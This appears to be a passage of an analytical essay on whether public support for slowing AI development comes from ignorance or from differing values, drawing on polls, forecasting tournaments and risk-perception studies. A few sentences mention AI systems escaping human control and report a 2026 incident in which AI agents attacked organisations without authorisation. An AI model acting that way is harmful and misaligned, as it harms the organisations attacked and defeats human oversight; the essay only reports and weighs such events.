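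A knowledge test also needs questions with agreed answers. A pollster can check whether someone knows that chatbots invent sources. But views on slowing AI development may depend more on how likely people think AI is to escape human control, and there is no agreed answer on how likely that is.

### Do people who know more want less slowing?

Education made no measurable difference to support for slowing AI development in the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed. The sample ranged from people who had not finished high school to people with postgraduate degrees, and the coefficient for education was 0.03 after controlling for age, gender, income and other characteristics. Less educated people don't seem to be more worried about AI either. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, people with at most a high school education were slightly more likely than others to say they didn't worry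 about it at all.

Bullock and colleagues found that people with more exposure to AI were less supportive of slowing its development. They asked people how often they encountered AI systems and how often they encountered news or stories about AI, and averaged the two answers on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (daily). Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with 0.16 standard deviations less support.

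This is enough to try the enlightened-preferences calculation, with exposure standing in for knowledge. The average person scored 1.38 on exposure and 4.79 on support for slowing, which ran from 1 to 7. In those units, each extra point of exposure goes with a fall in support of

0.16 × 1.56 / 1.41 ≈ 0.18,

where 1.56 and 1.41 are the standard deviations of support and exposure. If everyone had the maximum exposure of 5, predicted average support would be

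4.79 − 0.18 × (5 − 1.38) ≈ 4.1,

slightly above the neutral midpoint of 4. Exposure at that level would therefore remove most of the net support for slowing, if exposure were really the cause.

There are good reasons to doubt that it is. Exposure isn't the same as knowledge, since someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works. The link also disappeared once Bullock and colleagues controlled for trust in governments, AI companies and AI systems. Using AI may lead people to trust it, or people who already trust AI may use it more. Either way, the data don't suggest that exposure works mainly by correcting an exaggerated sense of danger. The correlation between exposure and perceived risk was only −0.11, so exposure accounts for about 1% of the variation. Exposure also didn't predict opposition to banning advanced AI, though it presumably would if contact with AI showed people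 that the danger was imaginary.

Using data from several countries and six further studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people with lower AI literacy were usually more receptive to AI. People they surveyed had expected the reverse. Literacy here means objective knowledge of AI, as The ARF's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds* explains, and receptivity means interest in having AI carry out tasks.

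Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, which may explain why they were keener on it. The link between knowledge and keenness changed for tasks that people don't think of as distinctively human, which supports this explanation. Beliefs about how capable or ethical AI is, and fear of its effect on humanity, did not explain the link.

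Someone can happily let AI write a letter and still want its development slowed, so receptivity to AI doesn't reveal a person's view on policy. But the finding undermines the assumption that learning about AI makes people more enthusiastic about it. In the model *r* × *H* > *C*, people who stop seeing AI as magical might expect less from it and so put a lower value on *C*, the benefits lost through delay. They would then have more reason to support slowing AI, even if their estimate of the danger stayed the same.

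The result also makes it harder to attribute experts' optimism to their knowledge. Experts know much more about AI than the public and expect much more good from it, but among ordinary consumers, those who know more about AI tend to be less interested in using it. Either knowledge has a different effect at the highest levels, or experts' optimism comes partly from the interest that drew them to the field. Tully and colleagues' tests can't show which explanation is right.

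Knowledge may also change how people respond to new information. Bullock and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko in which presenting AI automation as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. If people feared job losses out of ignorance, one would expect those who knew less to react more strongly.

Changes over time don't suggest that familiarity reassures people either. In early 2025, when many more Americans had used chatbots, Rethink Priorities asked about 5,600 adults how much they worried about AI. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen adult would be more worried than one chosen in April 2023, counting ties as half. A figure of 50% would mean no change. This is a weak test because AI and the news about it had also changed. People who understood the technology better might have worried more only because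 it had become more powerful.

### What happens when people get information?

Experiments avoid the problem of self-selection if researchers decide at random who receives information. The best-known study of informed opinion on AI instead briefed every participant. In February 2024, the Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, took 3,610 registered voters from an opt-in panel through what it calls a policymaking simulation (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). Respondents read a briefing and rated arguments for and against each proposal before giving their recommendation. Experts on each side of the debate checked the text for accuracy and balance.

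The briefing began with benefits, including new drugs, earlier detection of tumours and several trillion dollars of economic growth. It then covered harms, from biased decisions to AI systems that humans could no longer control, and added that some experts considered such fears exaggerated. Before evaluating any proposal, 27% of respondents said they had read or heard a lot about recent developments in AI, 48% some, 21% a little and 4% nothing.

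The proposal closest to slowing AI development would require AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass a government test before being used. Most respondents found four of the five arguments against it convincing, but 81% supported it in the end. About three-quarters also wanted the United States to work to establish an international organisation with intrusive powers to monitor and regulate large AI projects.

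The group asked again about most of the proposals in July and August 2025, with 1,202 adults. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives 79% support for testing before use. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that so much caution would hurt innovation, and between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. For any one of the opposing arguments, then, at least

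59 + 79 − 100 = 38%

of adults accepted it as convincing and still supported the tests. These people can't have favoured regulation only because they had never heard what it might cost.

Kull and colleagues asked for recommendations only after the briefing and had no comparison group that went without one, so the results can't show whether the briefing raised or lowered support. As a rough comparison, Rethink Priorities found 70% support for drug-style regulation of AI in April 2023, without a briefing. Kull and colleagues found 81% after theirs, which gives no sign that support collapses when people hear both sides, but the questions, dates and samples differ. The briefing also told respondents that testing AI would resemble testing new drugs, a comparison that makes testing look good to most people.

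Testing the software used for lending or hiring is also different from slowing AI development. A company could train larger models as fast as it liked and still have the finished products tested before banks used them. The study is better evidence that informed people will accept delay in exchange for safety than that they want AI development to slow down.

Rethink Priorities' pause question gave people much less information, but it was about slowing research. Support was 7 to 10 points lower than in YouGov's polls. If mentioning technology leaders who disagreed explains the whole difference, it had about as large an effect as knowledge does in the invented example. But the polls also differed in other ways, and respondents were not randomly assigned to them.

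Information can also raise people's estimates of the danger. In March 2026, people at a Harvard University book event answered the same questions before and after hearing the case that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimated chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both times. People who knew little about the arguments beforehand changed their estimates most.

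| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Unchanged | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, familiarity did not correlate significantly with estimates of the risk. If ignorance made people exaggerate the danger, the newcomers should have given higher estimates than the others, and they didn't. But everyone had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the newcomers were not typical of people who know little about AI.

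The changes after the event are no better a guide to what a well-informed public would think. The main speaker, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. He wrote up the results with the physicist Greg Kestin, who moderated a 35-minute conversation and raised counterarguments. The poll was anonymous, but an audience that had just heard a persuasive case may still have felt some pressure to agree with it. A talk by an optimist might have lowered estimates by as much.

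Newcomers' confidence also rose by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Soares and Kestin take the link between higher estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people were genuinely updating their beliefs. That may be so, but people can become more confident and more mistaken at the same time. Newcomers moved most, which suggests that many people's views on AI risk are unsettled and that whoever informs them has considerable influence over what they come to believe.

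Deliberative polls try to reduce that influence. The organisers survey a random sample, give participants a balanced briefing, let them talk in small groups and question experts with opposing views, and then survey them again. Citizens' panels are similar but smaller, and usually ask participants to agree on recommendations. The Maryland study included a balanced briefing but no discussion or first survey, while the Harvard event had a first survey but neither a random sample nor a neutral programme. The error explanation would be supported if support for slowing fell after deliberation, and fell more than in a comparison group that answered both surveys without taking part. A rise would suggest that the public would want more caution if it knew more.

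### Disagreement about jobs runs both ways

Pew's 2024 surveys show why the choice of forecasts matters when judging whether the public is mistaken. In those surveys, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. Taken alone, those figures suggest that the public is more pessimistic overall.

For truck drivers, the order is reversed. McClain and colleagues found that 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. Some of this difference arises because 13% to 26% of the public were unsure, depending on the job. Even if 26% were unsure about truck drivers, the share of those with an opinion who expected fewer jobs would be about 45% (33/0.74), well below the experts' 62%.

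The two groups were closer on other occupations. About three-quarters of each expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about half or more of each expected fewer for journalists, software engineers and factory workers. The public was more likely than experts to expect job losses for musicians, teachers and doctors, though fewer than half of either group did.

If the experts are right about all of this, the public overestimates the threat to teachers and underestimates the threat to truck drivers. A truck driver who learned what experts expect would have more reason to want delay, but better information would make other people less worried, so its overall effect on support for slowing AI development would be hard to predict.

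The experts may also be wrong. Pew's experts know more than most people about what a driverless truck can do, but how many drivers lose their jobs also depends on freight prices, insurers, unions and the law. Expertise in AI gives no special insight into those. The forecasts run to 2044, so for now they show only that the public disagrees with AI experts about jobs, not that the public is mistaken.

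## Does the public judge the risk better?

Even if the public knows less than AI experts about how AI works, it might have a better estimate of *r*, the amount by which slowing AI development would reduce risk. Researchers test how well people predict by comparing the probabilities they state with what happens afterwards.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration isn't enough by itself. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to take an umbrella. The Brier score penalises unhelpful forecasts of this kind as well as badly calibrated ones. It is the average, over all of a person's forecasts, of

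(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability the person stated and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose Ann gives rain an 80% chance on Monday and a 10% chance on Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday. Her score is

½ × [(0.8 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)²] = 0.025.

Ben says 50% for both days and scores 0.25, the score anyone gets by always saying 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, also converts Brier scores to a percentage scale. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, always guessing 50% earns 50% on that scale, and perfect foresight earns 100%.

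Scoring works for rain because there are many days to check. Human extinction happens once or never. Suppose Ann now puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% and Ben puts it at 15%, roughly the medians for AI researchers and the American public in 2023. If humanity survives, Ann gets the better score, but Ben also thought survival much the likelier outcome. The evidence would favour Ann's figure over Ben's by only

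0.95 / 0.85 ≈ 1.12 to 1.

It would take about 27 such worlds, all surviving, to favour her figure by 20 to 1, and nobody will be able to calculate the scores if humanity doesn't survive.

### Who predicts AI better?

Researchers can score forecasts about smaller and nearer events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The institute has since checked the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are known. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields.

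A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, so people who tend to overestimate small chances would have scored badly. The sample was also better educated than the public as a whole, and the questions covered energy and weapons as well as AI.

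A crowd is often more accurate than its members because individual errors cancel out. In the tournament, taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If a lay crowd gained as much, its median would still be about 0.8 standard deviations less accurate than a typical participant. Errors that everyone shares, for instance because they read the same alarming news, would not cancel out.

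Specialists and superforecasters have both forecast AI progress poorly, expecting it to be slower than it was. Specialists had given an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did. Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.84 and 0.95 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

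The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), allows a direct comparison of both groups with the public. The institute regularly puts the same questions to superforecasters, members of the public and a group of experts that includes computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The table shows answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

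| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year by which 80% success on 8-hour tasks is as likely as not (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

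The tasks are software tasks chosen by METR, and a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, which was more than seven months away. The public will be the closest of the three groups only if the record grows by less than six minutes between May and the end of December.

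One question isn't enough to rank the groups, especially when their medians are within half an hour of each other. Their forecasts for 8-hour tasks differ more, and the public's two medians imply an oddly abrupt slowdown. The record would double in the last eight months of 2026 and then take about ten years to grow by a factor of 2.7. The other two groups also expected a slowdown, but a milder one. The survey told people where the record stood, which may have kept the public's short-run guesses close to the other groups'. The public had less to guide it on the more distant date.

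In the panel's first three rounds, in 2025, the public's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. In one of the exceptions, from late 2025, the public expected three companies with five or fewer employees to be worth $10 billion each by the end of 2031, a year earlier than experts did and two years earlier than superforecasters did.

The experts' forecasts have also been too low. In the same round, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader pointed out below the post that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already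 solved three of them. The jump is therefore less impressive than it looks, but the forecast was still wrong. The public usually expects even less progress than experts do, so it is probably the worse judge of how fast AI will improve.

The public is not necessarily the worse judge of danger, since experts disagree widely about it. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and 10 superforecasters, about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of world energy use in a single year. The first group's median estimates were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The two groups remained far apart even when they assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times faster. METR warns that a pilot with 18 participants is only suggestive.

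In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-run questions did not correlate significantly with estimates of long-run risk. Short-run accuracy is therefore weak evidence for or against the public's fears, and the public's poor record does little to discredit them. But this result comes from specialists and superforecasters, and the correlation might differ in a group that included people as inaccurate as the public sample.

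### Expecting less from AI and still wanting it slower

At least in the 2023 surveys, the public wanted AI development slowed more often than specialists did, even though the public expects less progress. People who expect AI to improve slowly would seem to have less reason to slow it down.

Part of this puzzle may arise because the surveys sampled different kinds of people. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research, weighted to resemble the country. In the spring of 2026, 42% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 17% of American adults in Pew's 2024 survey. The two expert samples differed by less than two points. Pessimism about AI seems to have grown since 2024, so time is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap between the public samples. LEAP's public sample is probably more hopeful about AI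 than people who answer opinion polls, and perhaps less keen to slow it.

But the pattern also appears within a single sample. In the Bryson Gillette survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, few Americans thought that AI at the level of a human expert would quickly lead to superhuman AI, but nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Most of those who wanted this must have done so without expecting a sudden leap. Half of the sample thought that companies would develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and a person can object to that no matter when they expect it to happen.

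Concern about present harms explains much of this. Weak AI can do damage if people rely on it, so a low opinion of the technology can be a reason for caution. Gallup found in 2026 that Americans still thought AI performed worse than people on every task in its survey, yet most expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In March, 76% told Quinnipiac University that they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. LEAP's results fit this account. The public expected AI to be less helpful in solving problems than experts did, but was just as likely as experts to expect harm to relationships. Someone who expects smaller benefits and similar harms has good reason to want a slower pace, even if they expect AI's abilities to be modest.

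Demand for oversight also came before the recent alarm about superhuman systems. Sacchi and Buzzelli report that in the spring of 2024, majorities in all 11 countries they surveyed already wanted an independent regulator for generative AI. Supporters of the radical right were as sensitive as other respondents to AI's effects on jobs.

A low forecast is even more compatible with the answer "too fast". Questions about pace concern the present, and many Americans find that AI is developing faster than they expected. People who expected little are most likely to be surprised, and they may have had less time to prepare.

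Some people's caution depends little on how likely they think disaster is. Common Dreams reported one pause supporter's argument that even a 5% chance of a released bioweapon, an entrenched dictatorship or an economy wrecked by a rogue AI hacker was too high. Someone can accept this argument and still think disaster very unlikely. Others may object to AI on principle, but they don't seem to be a majority. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits.

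Finally, some people may not connect their forecasts with their politics. *NEW POLL*, by Jain, describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of everyone surveyed, left AI off their list. They may think extinction is too distant to vote on or beyond any politician's control, or they may not really believe it is likely.

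### How likely do people think a catastrophe is?

In the six-country Public First poll of September 2026, an average of 12% agreed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to Irtafax. Between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk, while 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none. Americans were more alarmed than average, with 17% answering "almost certainly", 20% seeing a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze.

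These answers are hard to compare with an expert's 5% because the words have no fixed values. The median respondent chose "moderate", since 37% chose something stronger and 37% chose something weaker or didn't know. If "moderate" means 3%, that person is less worried than the median AI researcher, but if it means 30%, they are six times as worried. The national average depends mostly on the people who chose "almost certainly". If they meant 95%, their answers alone add 16 points to it.

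Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but concern is an even less direct measure of how likely people think the threat is than these verbal answers are.

Asking for a number doesn't solve the problem. In a 2023 experiment, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. The estimates differ by a factor of

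0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000.

With 8 billion people alive, a 5% risk means 400 million expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 15 million means about 530. The higher estimate would justify almost any delay, and the lower one very little.

Each format affects answers differently. A verbal scale lets respondents decide what "significant" means, and they may choose a stronger word because the outcome would be terrible rather than because they think it likely. Percentages encourage round numbers, so people who think the chance is tiny but real will often say 1%, the smallest whole percentage above zero. Others may say 50% because they have no idea. Odds make it easy to express very small chances, and the examples suggest that the question is about such chances. The odds version differed from the percentage version in both its scale and its examples, so comparing the two can't show which mattered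 more.

A format effect this large can arise only when people have no firm estimate to report. Either the 5% or the 1 in 15 million could be closer to the truth, since the examples could have drawn people too low or the percentage scale could have kept them too high. Public and expert estimates are therefore comparable only if both groups answered in the same format. The 15% that Rethink Priorities estimated for the American public and the 5% from AI authors were at least both percentages.

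Experts' numbers can be misread too. LEAP asked its panel what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average expert answered 23%, and the institute first published this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could answer 23% whether they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" or thought this only slightly more likely than not. After readers objected, the institute reworded the result.

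### Did 2026 prove the public right?

For at least three years, many Americans wanted AI to slow down while researchers were divided. By mid-September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in that July, several heads of AI companies also wanted a slower pace. One possible interpretation is that the public saw the danger before the people building the technology did.

The argument that the public judges the risk better has some merit. If slowing was wise in 2026, it may well have been wise in 2023, when the public already favoured it. Experts who were comfortable with the pace in 2023 may also have relied on forecasts that greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress. People whose caution never depended on a forecast were less vulnerable to that mistake.

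A person can be right about a policy for the wrong reasons. A passenger who refuses to board a ferry because he dislikes its colour has made a good decision if the hull is cracked, but that is no reason to trust his judgement of other ships. Similarly, a voter who wanted AI slowed in 2023 to protect jobs may have favoured the right policy without judging the risk of catastrophe well.

The public's forecasts count against the claim that it had the right reasons. The September warnings were largely about rapid progress. Sacchi and Buzzelli describe former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's fear that AI systems that can act on their own and eventually improve themselves could escape human control. But the public had generally expected less progress of this kind than experts did.

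Experts' views of AI's overall importance have been moving further from the public's. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026 how large AI's effect would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8 and agriculture is at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels, and the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled. Industry leaders seem to have come to support the policy the public favours because they expect AI to have a larger effect than much of the public does.

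The break-in showed that AI agents can attack real organisations without authorisation, which is evidence of a failure of control. It is much weaker evidence about extinction. *Don't believe the doomers* (Clark and Haeck, 2026) reports that European technology leaders and cybersecurity experts think the existential fear masks what is really a cybersecurity problem. If they are right, slowing AI development would help mainly by giving people time to build defences. The break-in doesn't show how much that time would help, because nobody knows whether it would have happened if AI had developed more slowly.

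The break-in was not quite what most people feared, either. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the September poll that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Crediting the public with predicting the break-in would require knowing how likely the public and experts each thought such an event was beforehand. General unease doesn't count as a prediction, because almost any bad news would seem to confirm it.

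Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, takes the opposite view. Magyar Nemzet reports that he sees the six-country results as a familiar kind of technology panic, in which people fear a technology before they have much experience with it, and that about a third of respondents had never or only very rarely used AI software. Inexperience does explain some people's fears, but it doesn't show that the fears are mistaken, because daily use of a chatbot reveals little about whether a far more powerful system would escape control.

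The movement of experts towards the public doesn't prove that the public was right either, since two groups can agree and both be wrong. The executives had evidence in September 2026 that nobody had in 2023, and good forecasters change their minds in response to new evidence. Some of the agreement also isn't independent. Digi24 reports that when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, joined the calls for restraint, she argued that if the people developing the technology were clear, Europe should be too. Her support adds little to the evidence about the risk, because she was relying on the developers' views.

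A fair test would record each group's forecasts of specific harms before anyone knows the outcome. LEAP has begun to do this. In its ninth round, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public about smaller AI disasters, losses from cybercrime and the date when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. More questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risk. If the public's forecasts of harm proved more accurate than the experts', that would be much better evidence for the public's judgement than executives changing their minds.

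## Do the public and experts want different things?

Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about slowing AI if they attach different values to a catastrophe (*H*) or to delay (*C*). These values may differ because one person gains from AI while the other loses, or because they disagree about what matters.

### Who expects to gain

Pew's 2024 surveys found that AI experts were far more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them personally. McClain and colleagues report that 76% of experts expected to benefit and 15% expected harm, compared with 24% and 43% of the public. A third of the public were unsure. Excluding people who gave neither answer narrows the gap in expected benefit only from 52 points to 48. Female experts were less likely than male experts to expect a benefit (64% against 81%), but still far more likely than the public.

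The public was also more likely than experts to be highly concerned about job losses (56% against 25%) and about weaker connections between people (57% against 37%). Among experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public.

None of this shows that the groups have different moral values. Suppose a machine-learning engineer and a truck driver each care only about their own household's income. The engineer wants AI to advance quickly and the driver wants it to slow down, but they have the same values and would swap opinions if they swapped jobs. If their moral values differed, they would still disagree after swapping jobs. For example, the engineer might think that higher total income justified some people losing their livelihoods, while the driver thought it did not, whoever the losers were.

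Self-interest could influence the experts' answers. Since 76% expected to gain personally from AI and 56% expected it to be good for the country, at least a fifth expected to gain personally but did not expect AI to be good for the country. Those experts have a personal reason to want AI to advance that other citizens may not share, but McClain and colleagues' figures don't show whether those experts opposed slowing it.

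The public's worry about jobs seems to be partly about other people's jobs. CBS News reports that in September 2026 more American workers thought AI would make their own job easier than harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. A German survey found a similar pattern. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) had 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI rate short descriptions of what AI might do within ten years. On a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen), the public gave "destroys many jobs" an average of +46 and "threatens my professional future" −18. Half of the public sample was over 50, so some may have seen little threat to their own careers because they were retired or close to it.

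### What should come first?

In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, about 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times. Most also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important. About half said the same of technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with countries such as China. Republicans put more weight than Democrats on growth and competition, and Democrats put more on the environment, but most people in both parties considered human control and protecting workers important.

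Respondents could call every goal highly important, so these answers don't show how they would rank the goals. Questions that make people choose give similar results. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of the same month, 73% put safe development above staying ahead. In May, registered voters put protecting the public interest before promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). It is less clear which of the public's two leading concerns comes first. When asked whether economic disruption or a loss of human control worried them more, voters leaned towards economic disruption, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*.

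No published survey seems to have asked AI experts about AP-NORC's list of goals, so nobody knows whether they would order the goals differently. The nearest equivalent is a survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of them prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% prioritized the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The similarity to the 73% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll means little, because respondents decided for themselves how much risk was acceptable. Someone who finds the present risks acceptable could choose that answer and oppose any slowdown. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, according to The Decoder, so the result is also weak evidence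 of what company staff think.

Other surveys give only hints of what experts want. The UCL researchers wanted government money to go to AI for health care and education, and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. The MIT panel of 272 specialists rated risks rather than goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports the panel's results, lists competitive dynamics among the five most likely sources of severe harm. People who hold that view would probably not rank winning a race first on AP-NORC's list.

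Researchers and the public do seem to differ on one trade-off. Pollsters had earlier asked the British public how much accuracy they would give up in an AI system in return for an explanation of its decisions. When O'Donovan and colleagues put the same question to researchers, the researchers cared less about explanations than the public did. The difference could be one of values, if the public thinks that a person refused a loan is owed a reason, or one of beliefs, if researchers doubt that the explanations an AI system gives are accurate.

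### Dread, choice and fairness

Slovic, Fischhoff and their colleagues asked people to estimate deaths and also to rate each hazard on other scales, such as how much they dreaded it, whether those exposed had chosen it, and whether it could kill many people at once. This approach is called the psychometric model. Lay people's ratings of risk depended heavily on these qualities, while experts' ratings stayed closer to the number of deaths.

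If mountaineering and a chemical plant each killed 20 people a year, someone who counted only deaths should be equally willing to spend money on making either safer. Many people would act on the plant first, because climbers choose their risk and enjoy the climb, while the plant's neighbours never agreed to the danger and its owners take the profit.

Researchers disagree about whether to call such preferences a bias. The argument for calling them one is that a government that spends according to fear will save fewer lives than it could with the same money. The argument against is that consent and fairness matter in almost every other area of life. A surgeon, for example, may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the operation would probably help. Brauner and colleagues' review of earlier research contains both views. It cites a 2007 comparison of 375 lay people and 46 experts on nanotechnology,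 which found that their differences reflected value judgements as well as gaps in knowledge, and a 1998 study, which found that moral values affected views of nuclear waste more than cognitive factors did. But it also describes lay people as relying on intuition and emotion where experts use technical evidence.

Consent and fairness are easier to defend than dread, because a person can accept every official estimate of the number of deaths and still object on those grounds. Some dread may reflect a considered view that losing everyone at once is worse than losing the same number of people separately, since nobody would be left to rebuild. The rest may be a feeling that people would disown after seeing the figures. Researchers could test this by showing people the expected deaths and letting them revise their answers.

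All three qualities apply to AI. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who feared for his job, told the Associated Press that he had no way to control what happens with AI. AI researchers, by contrast, chose to enter the field, know more about what is coming and can leave. But in the UCL survey, a large majority of researchers also worried that AI's harms and benefits would fall unequally, and almost all thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, so concern about fairness can't easily explain why they were less inclined than the public to want AI slowed. No survey has yet compared how much weight researchers and the public give to consent.

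Many people also seem to value human control for its own sake. In the Rutgers survey of July 2026, 34% of Americans would let AI assist with hiring decisions if it did not make the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole decisions. Someone who wants a human to decide about parole may think that judges make fewer mistakes than AI, or that only a person has the right to keep someone in prison. Better AI would resolve only the first objection.

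### Do the groups weigh risk and benefit differently?

Brauner and colleagues tried to measure the weights directly. Each participant rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, for personal risk, for usefulness and for whether the development would be positive or negative overall. The team then averaged each person's answers and used a regression to estimate how the overall judgement (*V*) depended on perceived risk (*R*) and perceived benefit (*B*). On scales from −100 to +100, the results were

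AI academics: V = −10.1 − 0.195 × R + 0.623 × B

German public: V = −3.6 − 0.361 × R + 0.703 × B

A ten-point rise in perceived risk therefore goes with a fall of about 2 points in an academic's overall judgement and 3.6 points in a lay person's. To offset that, an academic would need to see about 3 points more benefit, and a lay person about 5. The 0.166 difference in how heavily the two groups weigh risk is probably not due to chance, because it is larger than its margin of error of about 0.13. The difference in how heavily they weigh benefit could easily be due to chance.

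Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does. However, the different weights account for none of the average gap in their data, so the finding supports the values explanation less strongly than it seems to. The academics' mean judgement of AI was −4.0 and the public's was −19.7. The table shows the result of applying each group's formula to the other group's perceptions.

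| | With the academics' perceptions (R = 19.3, B = 15.3) | With the public's perceptions (R = 34.7, B = −5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics' formula | −4 | −20 |
| Public's formula | 0 | −20 |

If the public saw as little risk and as much benefit in AI as the academics did, but kept its own weights, it would judge AI slightly more favourably than they do. With the public's perceptions, the two groups' formulas give almost the same result. The public gives risk more weight, which lowers its judgement, but the academics start from a lower baseline, and the two effects roughly cancel. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore comes from how much risk and benefit each group sees.

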